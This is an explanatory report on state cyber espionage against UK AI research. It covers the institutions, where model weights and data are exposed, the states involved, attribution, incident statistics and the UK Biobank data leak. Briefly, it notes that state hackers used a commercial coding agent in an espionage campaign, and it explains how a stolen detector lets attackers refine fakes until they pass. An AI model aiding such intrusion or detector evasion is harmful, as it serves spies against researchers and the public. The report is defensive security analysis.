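# State cyber espionage against UK AI research: who is behind it, what they want and what past campaigns show

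## UK AI research and what counts as state cyber espionage

Cyber espionage means secretly entering computer systems or accounts to obtain information for a state. Governments target ministries and arms makers, as well as universities, whose research they would otherwise have to buy, wait for or do without. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK authority on the problem. In September 2019 the NCSC judged it "almost certain", in *The cyber threat to Universities*, that state-backed hackers were trying to steal data from the sector for strategic gain. The assessment covers universities in general, not AI research specifically, but it is reasonable to infer that it applies there too.

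### The institutions

Several kinds of institution do AI research in the UK. They differ in how many people have legitimate access and in what outsiders have entrusted to them, both of which matter to an intruder.

University groups are the most open. A typical one has a professor or lecturer, a few postdoctoral researchers, some doctoral students and a changing set of visitors and outside co-authors. Public grants fund much of the work. In October 2026, UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder) announced 20 new AI fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. An AI group may well therefore hold patient records or engineering data alongside its algorithms.

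The Alan Turing Institute in London, the national institute for AI and data science, is moving from general academic work towards security. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found the institute's strategic alignment and value for money unsatisfactory, and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. George Williamson, who used to run the government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies, became head in 2026. By October he had made national resilience the main focus (Stan, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, 2026). Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reports that reviewers have since seen "positive progress" on value for money. Over the summer the institute was recruiting for research on using AI to protect critical national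 infrastructure from cyber attack. Such research can reveal where the infrastructure is weak, so the institute's files are probably becoming more sensitive as its mission narrows.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. They also credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI doesn't necessarily hold the models it tests, since a company can let testers query a model on the company's servers. But AISI's staff know where unreleased models are weak, and the institute could lose companies' goodwill after one serious leak.

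The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) were evaluating the latest generation of models. It is less clear which department the institute now belongs to. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Salmon (2026) reported in November, in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, that a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had begun publishing the government's work on research computing.

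The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership, and most of its academic work happens at its members' own sites. LASR (2024) announced its launch at a NATO conference that November, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists the partners: Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Turing, two government departments, the NCSC, GCHQ and Plexal, a London innovation company. Plexal also hosts a members' network. It reviews applications for relevance, and members can request day passes to a shared workspace in Stratford. The partnership therefore involves both an intelligence agency and visiting start-ups. Sensitive work is presumably kept away from the shared workspace, but when a university does research for LASR on its own network, the safety of that research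 depends on the university's security.

Company laboratories are the least open. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, has some of the most capable models in the world. It employs its researchers, issues their computers and decides what to publish, so it can enforce a single security policy, whereas a university may have dozens. But its staff also write papers with academics, and it has a research agreement with AISI.

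Researchers across the UK also share national AI supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 from Intel. Both entered service in July 2025, and their size was unchanged in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). A planned national supercomputer in Edinburgh is still in procurement, and EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, expects service to begin in early 2028. UK researchers and small firms can use the existing two for free. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to produce benefits there.

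In its first year, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. On a shared machine, an administrator's account gives access to far more files than an ordinary account, which is normally limited to those of its own project.

### One project from grant to publication

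Suppose a university group wins a grant to train a model that spots early dementia in hospital scans. (The example is close to life: Isambard-AI's users include researchers who study Alzheimer's disease with AI trained on NHS data.)

The scans and their diagnoses are the training data, the examples from which the model learns. During training, a program compares the model's answers with the correct ones, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model without the scans, the supercomputer or the people who built it.

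| Stage | What exists | Who can usually reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Research plan, budget, list of partners | Applicants, the university's research office, the funder's staff, outside reviewers |
| Data agreement | A contract, then the scans or a remote connection to them | The hospital, university contract and IT staff, researchers named in the agreement |
| Code | Programs that prepare the data and train the model | Everyone on the project, the company that hosts the code, past members with live accounts |
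| Training run | Working copies of data and code, logs, partly trained weights | Project members with accounts, the supercomputer's administrators |
| Trained model | Final weights and test results | Anyone who can read the folder, plus project partners |
| Draft paper | Results, methods, failed attempts that the authors may cut | Co-authors at every institution, editors, anonymous reviewers |
| Release | The paper, often the code, sometimes the weights | Anyone |

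Of the items in the table, the scans have the tightest access, because the hospital sets the terms and may insist that they never leave a secure environment that researchers log into from outside. Code is controlled much more loosely. The director of the Bristol centre told ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* that researchers who already use a public cloud can move their code straight onto the machine. The same code may therefore sit on a laptop, on a hosting service, in a commercial cloud and in Bristol, and an intruder needs to reach only the least protected copy.

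During a training run, the working data, the code and the partly trained weights share one storage system for days or weeks. The program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that allow the run to resume after a crash. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model, and a busy student is often responsible for deleting it afterwards. The files can be small enough to carry away easily. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

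After the group has its result, the draft paper passes among co-authors and reviewers for months before publication. Reviewers promise confidentiality, but the university can't control how secure their email is. A thief at this stage gains time, and the NCSC lists the chance for others to "publish first" among the harms of espionage. Publication ends that advantage, but the scans stay private, and the group may also withhold the model's weights because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

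### What the definition covers

An incident counts as state cyber espionage if someone secretly enters a system or account without permission, to obtain information, on behalf of a state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case that meets this definition. In November 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to harvest login details and sort stolen data in a campaign against roughly thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. (Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion.) The reported targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government, so the case is not evidence about espionage against UK universities.

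Ransomware differs from espionage in that its purpose is to make money. Criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment to unlock them, and many now copy the data first so that they can threaten to publish it. This copying, or exfiltration, can look exactly like espionage. But extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies benefit from never being noticed, so a count of known incidents will understate espionage, though nobody can say by how much. The NCSC expected crime to cause universities the most evident disruption and state espionage to cause the greater long-term damage.

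Hacktivists break into systems or knock websites offline to publicise a cause. Saboteurs want to damage or alter something. In AI research, that could mean secretly adding false examples to the training data so that the model learns from them. Sabotage may need the same access as espionage, so a university that finds an intruder early may be unable to tell which of the two the intruder intended.

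A researcher who copies their group's model weights for a foreign government is spying, but this is insider theft rather than cyber espionage because the university granted the access. If the researcher instead gives state-backed hackers a password and they log in with it, that is cyber espionage, because the hackers have no permission to use the system.

Lawful collaboration is not cyber espionage because it involves no intrusion, although it may serve the same end. The NCSC thought states were likely to use hacking instead of, or together with, research partnerships, seconded students and direct investment. A joint project can legally give a foreign military something it wants, and cyber security measures such as better passwords will not prevent that.

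The definition is harder to apply when a criminal steals an unpublished model from a university and then sells it to a foreign intelligence service. If an official commissioned the theft or told the thief what to look for, the thief was working for the state and the case qualifies. If the service got involved only after the theft, the break-in was ordinary crime and the state bought stolen goods. Repeat sales are more difficult to classify, because a thief who knows what the service pays for needs no instructions. It seems right to count a standing arrangement as direction, since the state's demand causes the break-ins. The university loses the same research either way, but the distinction complicates attribution because traces on the victim's network may lead to the thief and will seldom reveal the sale.

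A state that downloads a model whose makers have published the weights for anyone to use is not committing espionage, because it enters no system without permission and the makers meant strangers to have the files. If its army then uses the model in a way the licence forbids, it has only broken the licence. States can get capable models this way. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how American companies such as Meta pioneered open releases and Chinese companies now lead them. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

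Some publishers ask applicants for a name and an affiliation before releasing a model's weights to them, and a state employee could lie on the form. This covert acquisition is a borderline case, but it is better left outside the definition of state cyber espionage because the publisher granted the access, even though it was deceived about the recipient. Breaking in to take material the developers withheld, such as the training data or an unreleased version, would plainly count.

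### Why universities are hard to defend

Attackers most often get in by phishing, which exploits the openness of academic life. A phishing message tricks its reader into giving up a password or running malicious software. Spear-phishing is phishing written for one particular person. The NCSC observed that an attacker can use a university's own website to work out whom to target, how to reach them and what story they would believe. An AI researcher's page typically lists an email address, current projects and recent co-authors, so it takes little effort to write a invitation to review a paper on exactly the right subject. A 2017 survey cited by the NCSC found that phishing had affected seven in ten universities. The figure is old, but staff pages still give attackers at least as much information.

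A stolen password is especially useful at a university because students arrive and leave every year, visitors stay for a term, and research staff move on when a grant ends. The NCSC noted that this turnover makes it hard to keep people alert and to ensure that each account has access only while its owner needs it. Misuse is also harder to spot, because a midnight login from another country that would look alarming at a bank may be a doctoral student at a conference.

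Many of those people also use their own laptops and phones. A company can block devices it does not manage, but a university that blocked every student's own device would have trouble teaching. University IT staff often cannot tell whether a personal laptop has the latest security updates, or who else in the household uses it. If that laptop holds the login for a supercomputer, the research group is exposed to any security weakness in the laptop.

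University faculties and laboratories often keep their own private networks, which the NCSC thought were more vulnerable where central oversight was minimal. AI groups have particular reason to run their own, since they buy specialised machines and want to change the software on them every week. But the NCSC also pointed out that a university can put its most sensitive data on a separate network and guard it more strictly without closing the rest. This works only if someone knows which data are most sensitive, and a loosely run department quite possibly has no list.

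Universities also have a duty to share their research. UKRI requires open access to the research articles it funds, and academics build their careers on work that other people can read, check and reuse. Everyone in a research group notices when a security rule delays a paper or keeps out a co-author, but they might never have discovered the theft it prevents. When Jisc, the non-profit body that runs the UK's academic network, surveyed security staff in colleges and universities in 2018, only one response mentioned state activity as a worry.

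## Working out which states are interested and how often they attack

In its 2019 paper on universities, the NCSC noted that over the previous two years the UK government had attributed malicious cyber activity to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. British officials still worry about the same four states. These states want different things from research, and the evidence of interest in AI research in particular is much stronger for China than for the other three.

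### China

The plainest official statement came in July 2022, when Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, told business and academic leaders in London that anyone involved in cutting-edge technology, AI or advanced research probably has know-how of "material interest" to the Chinese Communist Party (MI5, 2022). He cited a remark by President Xi that China must find "asymmetrical" steps to overtake the West in core technologies where it could not otherwise catch up by 2050.

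MI5 infers a threat of theft from China's ambition to lead in AI, but plenty of countries have that ambition without stealing. Past cases are better evidence. In 2021, for example, a US court convicted the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets from the aviation sector. MI5 had worked with people in the UK whom Xu's network was also targeting. The case is good evidence that Chinese intelligence steals technology, though it concerned aerospace rather than AI. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, also said that his warning concerned the Chinese Communist Party and parts of the Chinese state, and that the presence of almost 150,000 Chinese students in UK universities was, "in almost all cases", good for both sides.

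Xu worked for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, as do the Chinese hackers the UK has accused most often. By 2022 the government had attributed three groups to the MSS, known to security companies as APT10, APT31 and APT40. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for skilled intruders who try to stay inside a network for a long time. China's armed forces also hack. In April 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, spoke of the "eye-watering" sophistication of China's military and intelligence agencies, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

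Private companies help states with cyber espionage. In August 2025 the UK and twelve other countries named three: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* describes them as suppliers to the Chinese intelligence services, within a wider market of security firms, data brokers and hackers for hire. Their known targets since 2021 included governments, telecoms and transport companies, hotels and military infrastructure, with a cluster of activity in the UK. The NCSC thought the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

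Universities are not on that list, so the case is evidence of how China organises its hacking, not of what it wants from AI laboratories. It also suggests that research groups that seem too obscure to interest a spy may still be targets. An intelligence service with a fixed staff has to choose its victims carefully, whereas contractors looking for sales can try to hack many organisations and offer the state whatever they find.

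### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has three main agencies that hack: the GRU (military intelligence), the FSB (the security service) and the SVR (foreign intelligence). Russia has long been interested in other countries' science. Neil Ashdown, a researcher at Royal Holloway, said in The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage* that during the Cold War, research security mostly meant stopping Soviet theft of science and technology. In July 2020, the NCSC and its American and Canadian counterparts accused APT29, a group the UK later said was part of the SVR, of targeting COVID-19 vaccine research.

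More recent British accusations concern sabotage and hijacked routers. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for trying to sabotage Poland's energy grid in December 2025, an attack that could have cut power to half a million people had it worked. In April 2026 the NCSC warned that the GRU was taking over routers in homes and small offices and diverting their traffic through its own servers, which lets it collect login details. This matters to universities because researchers who work from home depend on such routers.

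Iranian hackers have shown the most direct interest in universities themselves. In March 2018 the Foreign Office attributed a worldwide campaign against universities to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company which, according to US prosecutors, worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The NCSC also described fake login pages, many imitating university library systems, which outside researchers traced to Iranian hackers. Ordinary academic literature seems to have been a large part of what the hackers wanted, plausibly because sanctions make it hard for Iranian institutions to buy journals and software. If so, even a department with no secrets can be a target.

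In the April speech, Horne also accused Iran of using cyber operations against people in Britain whom it sees as threats to the regime. An Iranian-born academic who criticises the regime may therefore attract hackers who have no interest in the academic's research but will see it anyway once they are in the mailbox.

North Korea wants money and weapons technology. In December 2017 the Foreign Office blamed its Lazarus Group for WannaCry, the ransomware that had disrupted the National Health Service that May. In July 2024 the NCSC joined American and South Korean agencies in accusing another group, Andariel, of stealing defence, nuclear and engineering information for the country's weapons programmes. The agencies said Andariel was part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. North Koreans also take remote computing jobs abroad under false names.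 DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC and its allies exposed this scheme in the year to August 2025. The workers mainly want wages, but a university that unknowingly hired one would give a North Korean a legitimate account on its systems.

Reuters (2026) noted in June that China, Russia and Iran had each denied earlier British accusations. North Korea denied responsibility for WannaCry in 2017. These denials are little evidence either way, because a guilty government would deny an accusation as readily as an innocent one, but they are a reason to ask what evidence supports each accusation.

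For now it makes sense to treat the four states as separate threats, although one could pass stolen AI research to another. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) found early signs of cooperation on AI between pairs of these states but no direct evidence that all four work together, according to DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?* An AI group with limited time should think about China first, because MI5 named AI when it described what China wants. Russian, Iranian or North Korean interest in UK AI research is mostly inferred from cases involving vaccines, library holdings and weapons.

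### How investigators decide who did it

When a university's IT staff find an unfamiliar program sending files from a server to an address abroad, attribution usually starts from that address. Intruders need servers to receive the data, domain names for their fake login pages, and accounts to rent both. Investigators check who registered these and whether the same ones appeared in earlier intrusions. They also take the program apart, looking for code, encryption keys or mistakes they have seen before. A match in either the infrastructure or the program links the intrusion to a known group, but does not yet establish who is behind that group.

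Working hours can help identify which state the intruders work for. If they are active from nine to six in the UTC+8 time zone and go quiet over Chinese New Year, they probably work in China, although Singapore and Taiwan keep the same time and celebrate the same holiday. Hackers who rest on Fridays and work on Sundays fit Iran better than Russia. Targets can also be a clue, since few states are likely to sponsor a group that breaks into both Tibetan charities and aircraft makers. Attacks on AI research are a weaker clue because nearly every government would like to have that research.

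Secret intelligence can answer questions that these traces leave open. An agency may have intercepted the hackers' messages, recruited one of them or broken into their computers. The NCSC, as part of GCHQ, can draw on such material but generally cannot publish it. Outsiders can't check the decisive evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust the agency.

Attributing an intrusion to a state takes three judgements: that a known group carried it out, that the group belongs to a particular agency or company, and that it was acting for the state at the time. If each is 85% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is only about 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Contractors make the third judgement harder, because a company that hacks for an intelligence service may also hack for itself.

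The NCSC expresses its judgements using the PHIA probability yardstick, a fixed set of phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities. The yardstick is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets standards for UK intelligence analysts.

| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
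| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

These probability terms can mean something different from what a reader would guess. "Realistic possibility" means a chance not far short of even, which is higher than the phrase suggests. "Likely" is weaker than it sounds. When the NCSC judged that espionage would "likely" cause greater long-term damage, it left at least a one in four chance that this was wrong. It used a much firmer term, "almost certain", about the theft of university data.

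Analysts also state their confidence, which describes how good the evidence is and is separate from probability. In the Mabna case, the Foreign Office gave both, saying the NCSC had "high confidence" that the institute was "almost certainly" responsible. An analyst with one weak source might think something highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement, and a single new report could overturn it.

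Hackers have planted false clues that led, or nearly led, investigators to blame the wrong attacker. In October 2020 the UK government said that the GRU had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. A year earlier the NCSC and the US National Security Agency said that Turla, a group with links to Russia, had broken into Iranian hackers' systems and used their tools and servers against its own targets. This was harder to detect because the clues were genuine, and anyone who relied on infrastructure and malware would have blamed Iran.

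Attribution probably fails more often for less dramatic reasons. IT staff may wipe an infected server before anyone copies the evidence. Several groups may use the same program because they bought it or found it online. Security companies also define groups differently. The NCSC could say only that the activity of the three Chinese companies "partially overlaps" with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon, so a report about Salt Typhoon may not be about those companies. Governments also choose when to accuse, so a state that the UK has not named for an intrusion may be innocent, or the UK may lack proof or have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet.

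### What officials have told universities

Officials have given universities three main warnings. Only the earliest is mainly about hacking, though people often cite all three as if they were about the same danger.

In its September 2019 paper, the NCSC listed what a state might want from a university: emails, bulk personal information on staff and students, technical documentation, and sensitive research and intellectual property. It thought it highly likely that states target UK universities to benefit themselves rather than to harm the UK. It also saw a realistic possibility that the cyber threat to universities would grow if the government scrutinised foreign investment more closely, because states that could no longer gain access through investment would look for another route.

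That condition has since been met. The National Security and Investment Act has given ministers stronger powers to examine investments since January 2022, and McCallum said in July 2022 that some of the cases coming through involved data and AI. The counts below can't show whether more hacking followed.

On 25 April 2024 McCallum and Felicity Oswald, then interim head of the NCSC, briefed the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group of 24 leading research universities on the theft of sensitive research by any means, including hacking. The government's press release named no state, but The Record reported that an internal review had concluded that countries such as China were using "overt and covert mechanisms" to acquire intellectual property. Ministers were considering security vetting for key researchers in a small proportion of academic work, especially research with both civilian and military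 uses. Ashdown doubted that such work would be easy to identify and gave AI as a prime example, because a project that is not obviously sensitive may have unforeseen uses.

At a larger briefing in February 2026, McCallum and Horne spoke to leaders of more than 70 universities about a different subject, foreign interference, which included attempts to shape or censor research and teaching. According to the UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*, McCallum described how hostile states use professional networking sites and financial lures to cultivate staff and students. The government put £3 million into countermeasures, including a way for senior university leaders to report interference to it directly.

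The published account of that event does not mention stolen data. Given his job, Horne may well have discussed hacking at the briefing, but the public record is not evidence that cyber theft from universities has increased. A state that pressures a lecturer to drop a seminar on Xinjiang does harm, but a research group cannot use such cases to judge the risk to its model weights.

### What the counts measure

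The best figures on universities come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which included telephone interviews with 49 higher education institutions between August and December 2025. Of these, 48 (98%) had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, compared with 43% of businesses, and 29% were experiencing one at least weekly.

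"Breach or attack" is a very broad category, however. It includes phishing, and about half of the affected colleges and universities reported no harm to their systems. DSIT combined further and higher education for the detailed breakdown because few colleges took part. Among institutions that had identified any incident, 96% had seen phishing, but only 17% had found outsiders accessing files or networks without permission, fewer than had caught their own staff (29%) or students (23%) doing so. The 17% figure is the survey's closest measure of cyber espionage, but it doesn't separate intelligence services from criminals and teenage hackers.

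The survey covered only 49 institutions, so the margins of error are wide, up to 11.9 percentage points either way. DSIT advises treating changes between years as indicative only. The share of institutions with weekly incidents fell from 34% to 29% in a year, but that change is too small to be meaningful at this sample size. Infosecurity Magazine highlighted a rise from 91% to 98% in the share with any incident, but the earlier survey covered only 32 institutions.

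The NCSC instead counts the incidents that victims report to it and those it helps with. According to Constantin, it received 1,831 reports between September 2025 and August 2026, supported the victims in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The figures for the previous year were 1,727, 429 and 204, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). So reports rose slightly, while nationally significant cases fell by more than half.

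That fall offers little comfort. In April 2026 Horne said that the NCSC was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same rate as the previous October. At that rate, September to March alone would have produced about 120 incidents, more than the 80 in the final count for the whole year. The NCSC may have raised its threshold, or Horne may have used an average that reached back into the year before, but both explanations are guesses. Until someone explains the gap, the two years are not comparable. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne forecast a rise, expecting AI to let attackers find and exploit old software flaws on a new scale, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

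The rating is also a poor guide to espionage, because the NCSC grades incidents largely by the disruption they could cause. According to Security on Screen, "highly significant", the second-highest grade, is for incidents that could seriously affect essential services. Secretly copying an unpublished model from a university would interrupt no service, so it could easily rank below a ransomware attack on a water company even if it harmed the country more in the long run.

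In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, Horne said the NCSC believed that about 75% of a group of more than 200 incidents had links to states. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, these incidents affected critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water, and the organisations that support it. Journalists have made much of the figure, reporting that states are behind three-quarters of attacks. Applying that share to universities would be a mistake, because they attract a great deal of ordinary fraud and phishing that has nothing to do with any government.

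| Figure | What it counts | Sector | Attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% (DSIT) | Institutions that noticed at least one breach or attack in a year | Higher education | Anyone |
| 1,831 (Constantin) | Reports to the NCSC, September 2025 to August 2026 | All | Anyone |
| 337 (Constantin) | Cases in which the NCSC gave support | All | Anyone |
| 80 (Constantin) | Incidents the NCSC rated nationally significant | All | Anyone, though Horne said in April that most now come from states |
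| About 75% of 200 or more (RUSI) | Incidents with suspected links to states, year to May 2026 | Critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations | States |

The table covers universities and states in separate rows, so none of these figures shows how many times state-backed hackers have broken into a UK university, let alone an AI group.

### How undetected intrusions distort a count

Even a list of every publicly known case would fall well short of that number. DSIT warns that its survey covers only attacks that institutions have identified themselves, and many of those never become public. The NCSC expected espionage to make its victims less attractive to investors, which gives universities a reason to keep quiet. Intelligence agencies may also want attacks kept quiet so they can go on watching the intruders.

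Suppose, using invented numbers, that victims detect one state intrusion in five and that half of the detected cases become public. Then one intrusion in ten becomes public (1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10), and three public cases imply thirty intrusions. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If victims detect half of all intrusions and publish every one they find, the same three cases imply only six. If they detect one in ten and publish a quarter of those, the three cases imply 120.

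The same problem affects comparisons between states. If the thirty intrusions above were the work of one careful state, and a clumsier state broke in only twelve times but was caught half the time, the two would look equally active. With half of the detected cases published, each would have three public cases. Changes in detection also distort trends. If universities doubled their detection rate from one in five to two in five, the careful state's public cases would rise from three to six even if it made no more intrusions. This matters now because the share of higher education institutions that use or invest in threat intelligence rose from 72% to 92% in a year, according to DSIT, and better detection could make the next few years look worse than the last few.

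Wrong attributions, by contrast, inflate the count of state attacks. If only three cases are public, mistakenly blaming a foreign government for one criminal break-in matters a lot.

A lack of publicly known intrusions is also weaker evidence than it seems that none have happened. If state-backed hackers had broken into ten UK AI groups, and each intrusion independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none had become public.

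## Listing what an AI research group holds and ranking it by value to a foreign state

A research group can better judge how much a foreign state would want its work by listing what it holds and asking what a state could do with each item. Counts of past incidents don't measure this. *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (March 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, considers why states would want AI research. Megan Hughes of CETaS was the lead author (Digital Watch, *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security*), and academics at Cardiff University's Security, Crime and Innovation Institute co-wrote it (Cardiff University, *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research*, 2025). It is the first study of its kind to focus on AI, according to DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*.

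### Why AI research attracts states

CETaS argues that anyone who obtains the sensitive datasets behind a model could gain insights relevant to defence planning and intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. A state could also reverse-engineer an advance by working backwards from a finished model or program to how it was built. Much AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. For example, a model that counts lorries in satellite images for a transport study could probably be trained to count tanks. Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* lists dual use among the reasons for concern.

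Attackers can also use a stolen protective tool to get around the protection it provides. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives the example of attackers who study stolen tools for countering AI misuse to find new ways to evade detection. Suppose a university group builds a program that recognises AI-generated video. A propaganda unit with a stolen copy can run a fake through the program, alter whatever gave the fake away, and repeat until it passes. If the unit had to submit each attempt through the university's website, somebody might notice thousands of near-identical videos. With its own copy, the unit can test in private, and the university will go on trusting the detector.

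The CETaS report explains why a state might steal AI research, but evidence that states do so has to come from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the report mentions no theft from any named UK AI group. It also lists a recommendation for case studies of intercepted or disrupted threats, which suggests that researchers had few to learn from.

### Personal and defence data

Health data can stay valuable for a lifetime. A state could use it in bulk to train medical models or look for drug targets without spending years recruiting volunteers and following their health. It could also search the data for individuals, such as a senior official who has early dementia or an illness hidden from colleagues. A diagnosis loses some of its value when the patient retires, but a genome can stay useful for longer because it does not change and partly describes the patient's children.

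Biometric data is measurements of the body that identify a person, such as face images, fingerprints and voice recordings. AI groups collect it to build recognition systems. A foreign security service could use a stolen dataset to improve its own system, or to check whether a visiting businessman appears in the data under another name. A victim can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint. A face dataset does lose value as people age, though this may take decades.

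Location data is easy to underestimate because it often contains no names. If a phone spends its nights at one house and its working days at a naval base, the owner is probably one of a few people, and public records may show which one. Research on traffic, epidemics or mobile networks can involve millions of such traces. They become less useful for predicting people's movements within months, as people move house and change jobs. But an old trace can still help a counter-intelligence officer by showing that two people met in 2023.

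Defence datasets might include sonar recordings, drone footage or satellite images that analysts have labelled by hand. The labels are often worth more than the images. A rival with its own satellites can photograph the same airfield, but from the labels it can learn which vehicles British analysts recognise and which they confuse, and so what kind of camouflage works. That knowledge remains useful until the sensors or the equipment change, and armed forces keep both for a long time.

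### UK Biobank

The best-documented example of health data leaving its holder's control is UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and medical data on 500,000 volunteers. It has always been open to foreign scientists, and researchers anywhere may apply if they work for a recognised organisation and want to do health research in the public interest. The charity checks institutions and individuals against sanctions lists, and each institution signs a Material Transfer Agreement that forbids it to pass the data on.

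*Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ editorial, reports that UK Biobank has more than 22,000 users in 60 countries and that intelligence officials voiced concern in 2025 after one in five successful applications came from China. UK Biobank had held a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to use the resource. It defends the policy by saying that volunteers consented to international use, that the government supports its vetting, and that dementia and cancer research benefits from as many good scientists as possible. One member of its participants' advisory group thought it would be "petty and discriminatory" to refuse people for their nationality.

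These are good reasons to share the data, but they don't cover what happens to a copy after it leaves. From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers could download the data they needed but had to delete it when their project ended. In a report published in June, a committee of the charity's board found that about 700 institutions whose contracts had run out had not confirmed deletion (UK Biobank, 2026). Around 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data in April 2026.

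Some of that data has ended up on the open internet by accident. Journals often require authors to publish the code behind a paper, and some researchers have uploaded participants' data along with it. In March, just after the Guardian reported dozens of exposures, UK Biobank's chief executive told volunteers that the charity first found such a file in 2022 and now searches for them every day (Collins, 2026). One of the datasets contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

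A month later people in China tried to sell the data. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably Chinese, told UK Biobank about an offer on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The charity's monitoring had missed it. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar studies. Most offered either public statistics or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer participants' data, and Murray (2026) told MPs in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of these seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything.

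By then researchers were supposed to analyse the data only on UK Biobank's online platform. The platform blocked downloads of the charity's own files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the listings altered the records to look like results and then exported them. The hospitals concerned say that in two of the three cases, someone who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank has not fully explained the third case.

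Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records a peer in the Lords quoting Murray's statement to the Commons that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation and not a cyber-attack. The hospitals' later accounts suggest that "legitimate" was too generous, because borrowing a colleague's login broke the rules. Nothing published connects the sellers to a government. The committee said that it did not understand their standing or motives, and that it depended heavily on what the hospitals told it. The episode is not evidence of state espionage, but it does show that a state wanting the research data has easier options than hacking UK Biobank, such as a hospital that already has access or a forgotten copy on a server.

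How much harm a stolen copy could do depends on whether the thief can identify the people in it. UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers before researchers see the data. The campaign group medConfidential objects in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that this protects only people the thief knows nothing about.

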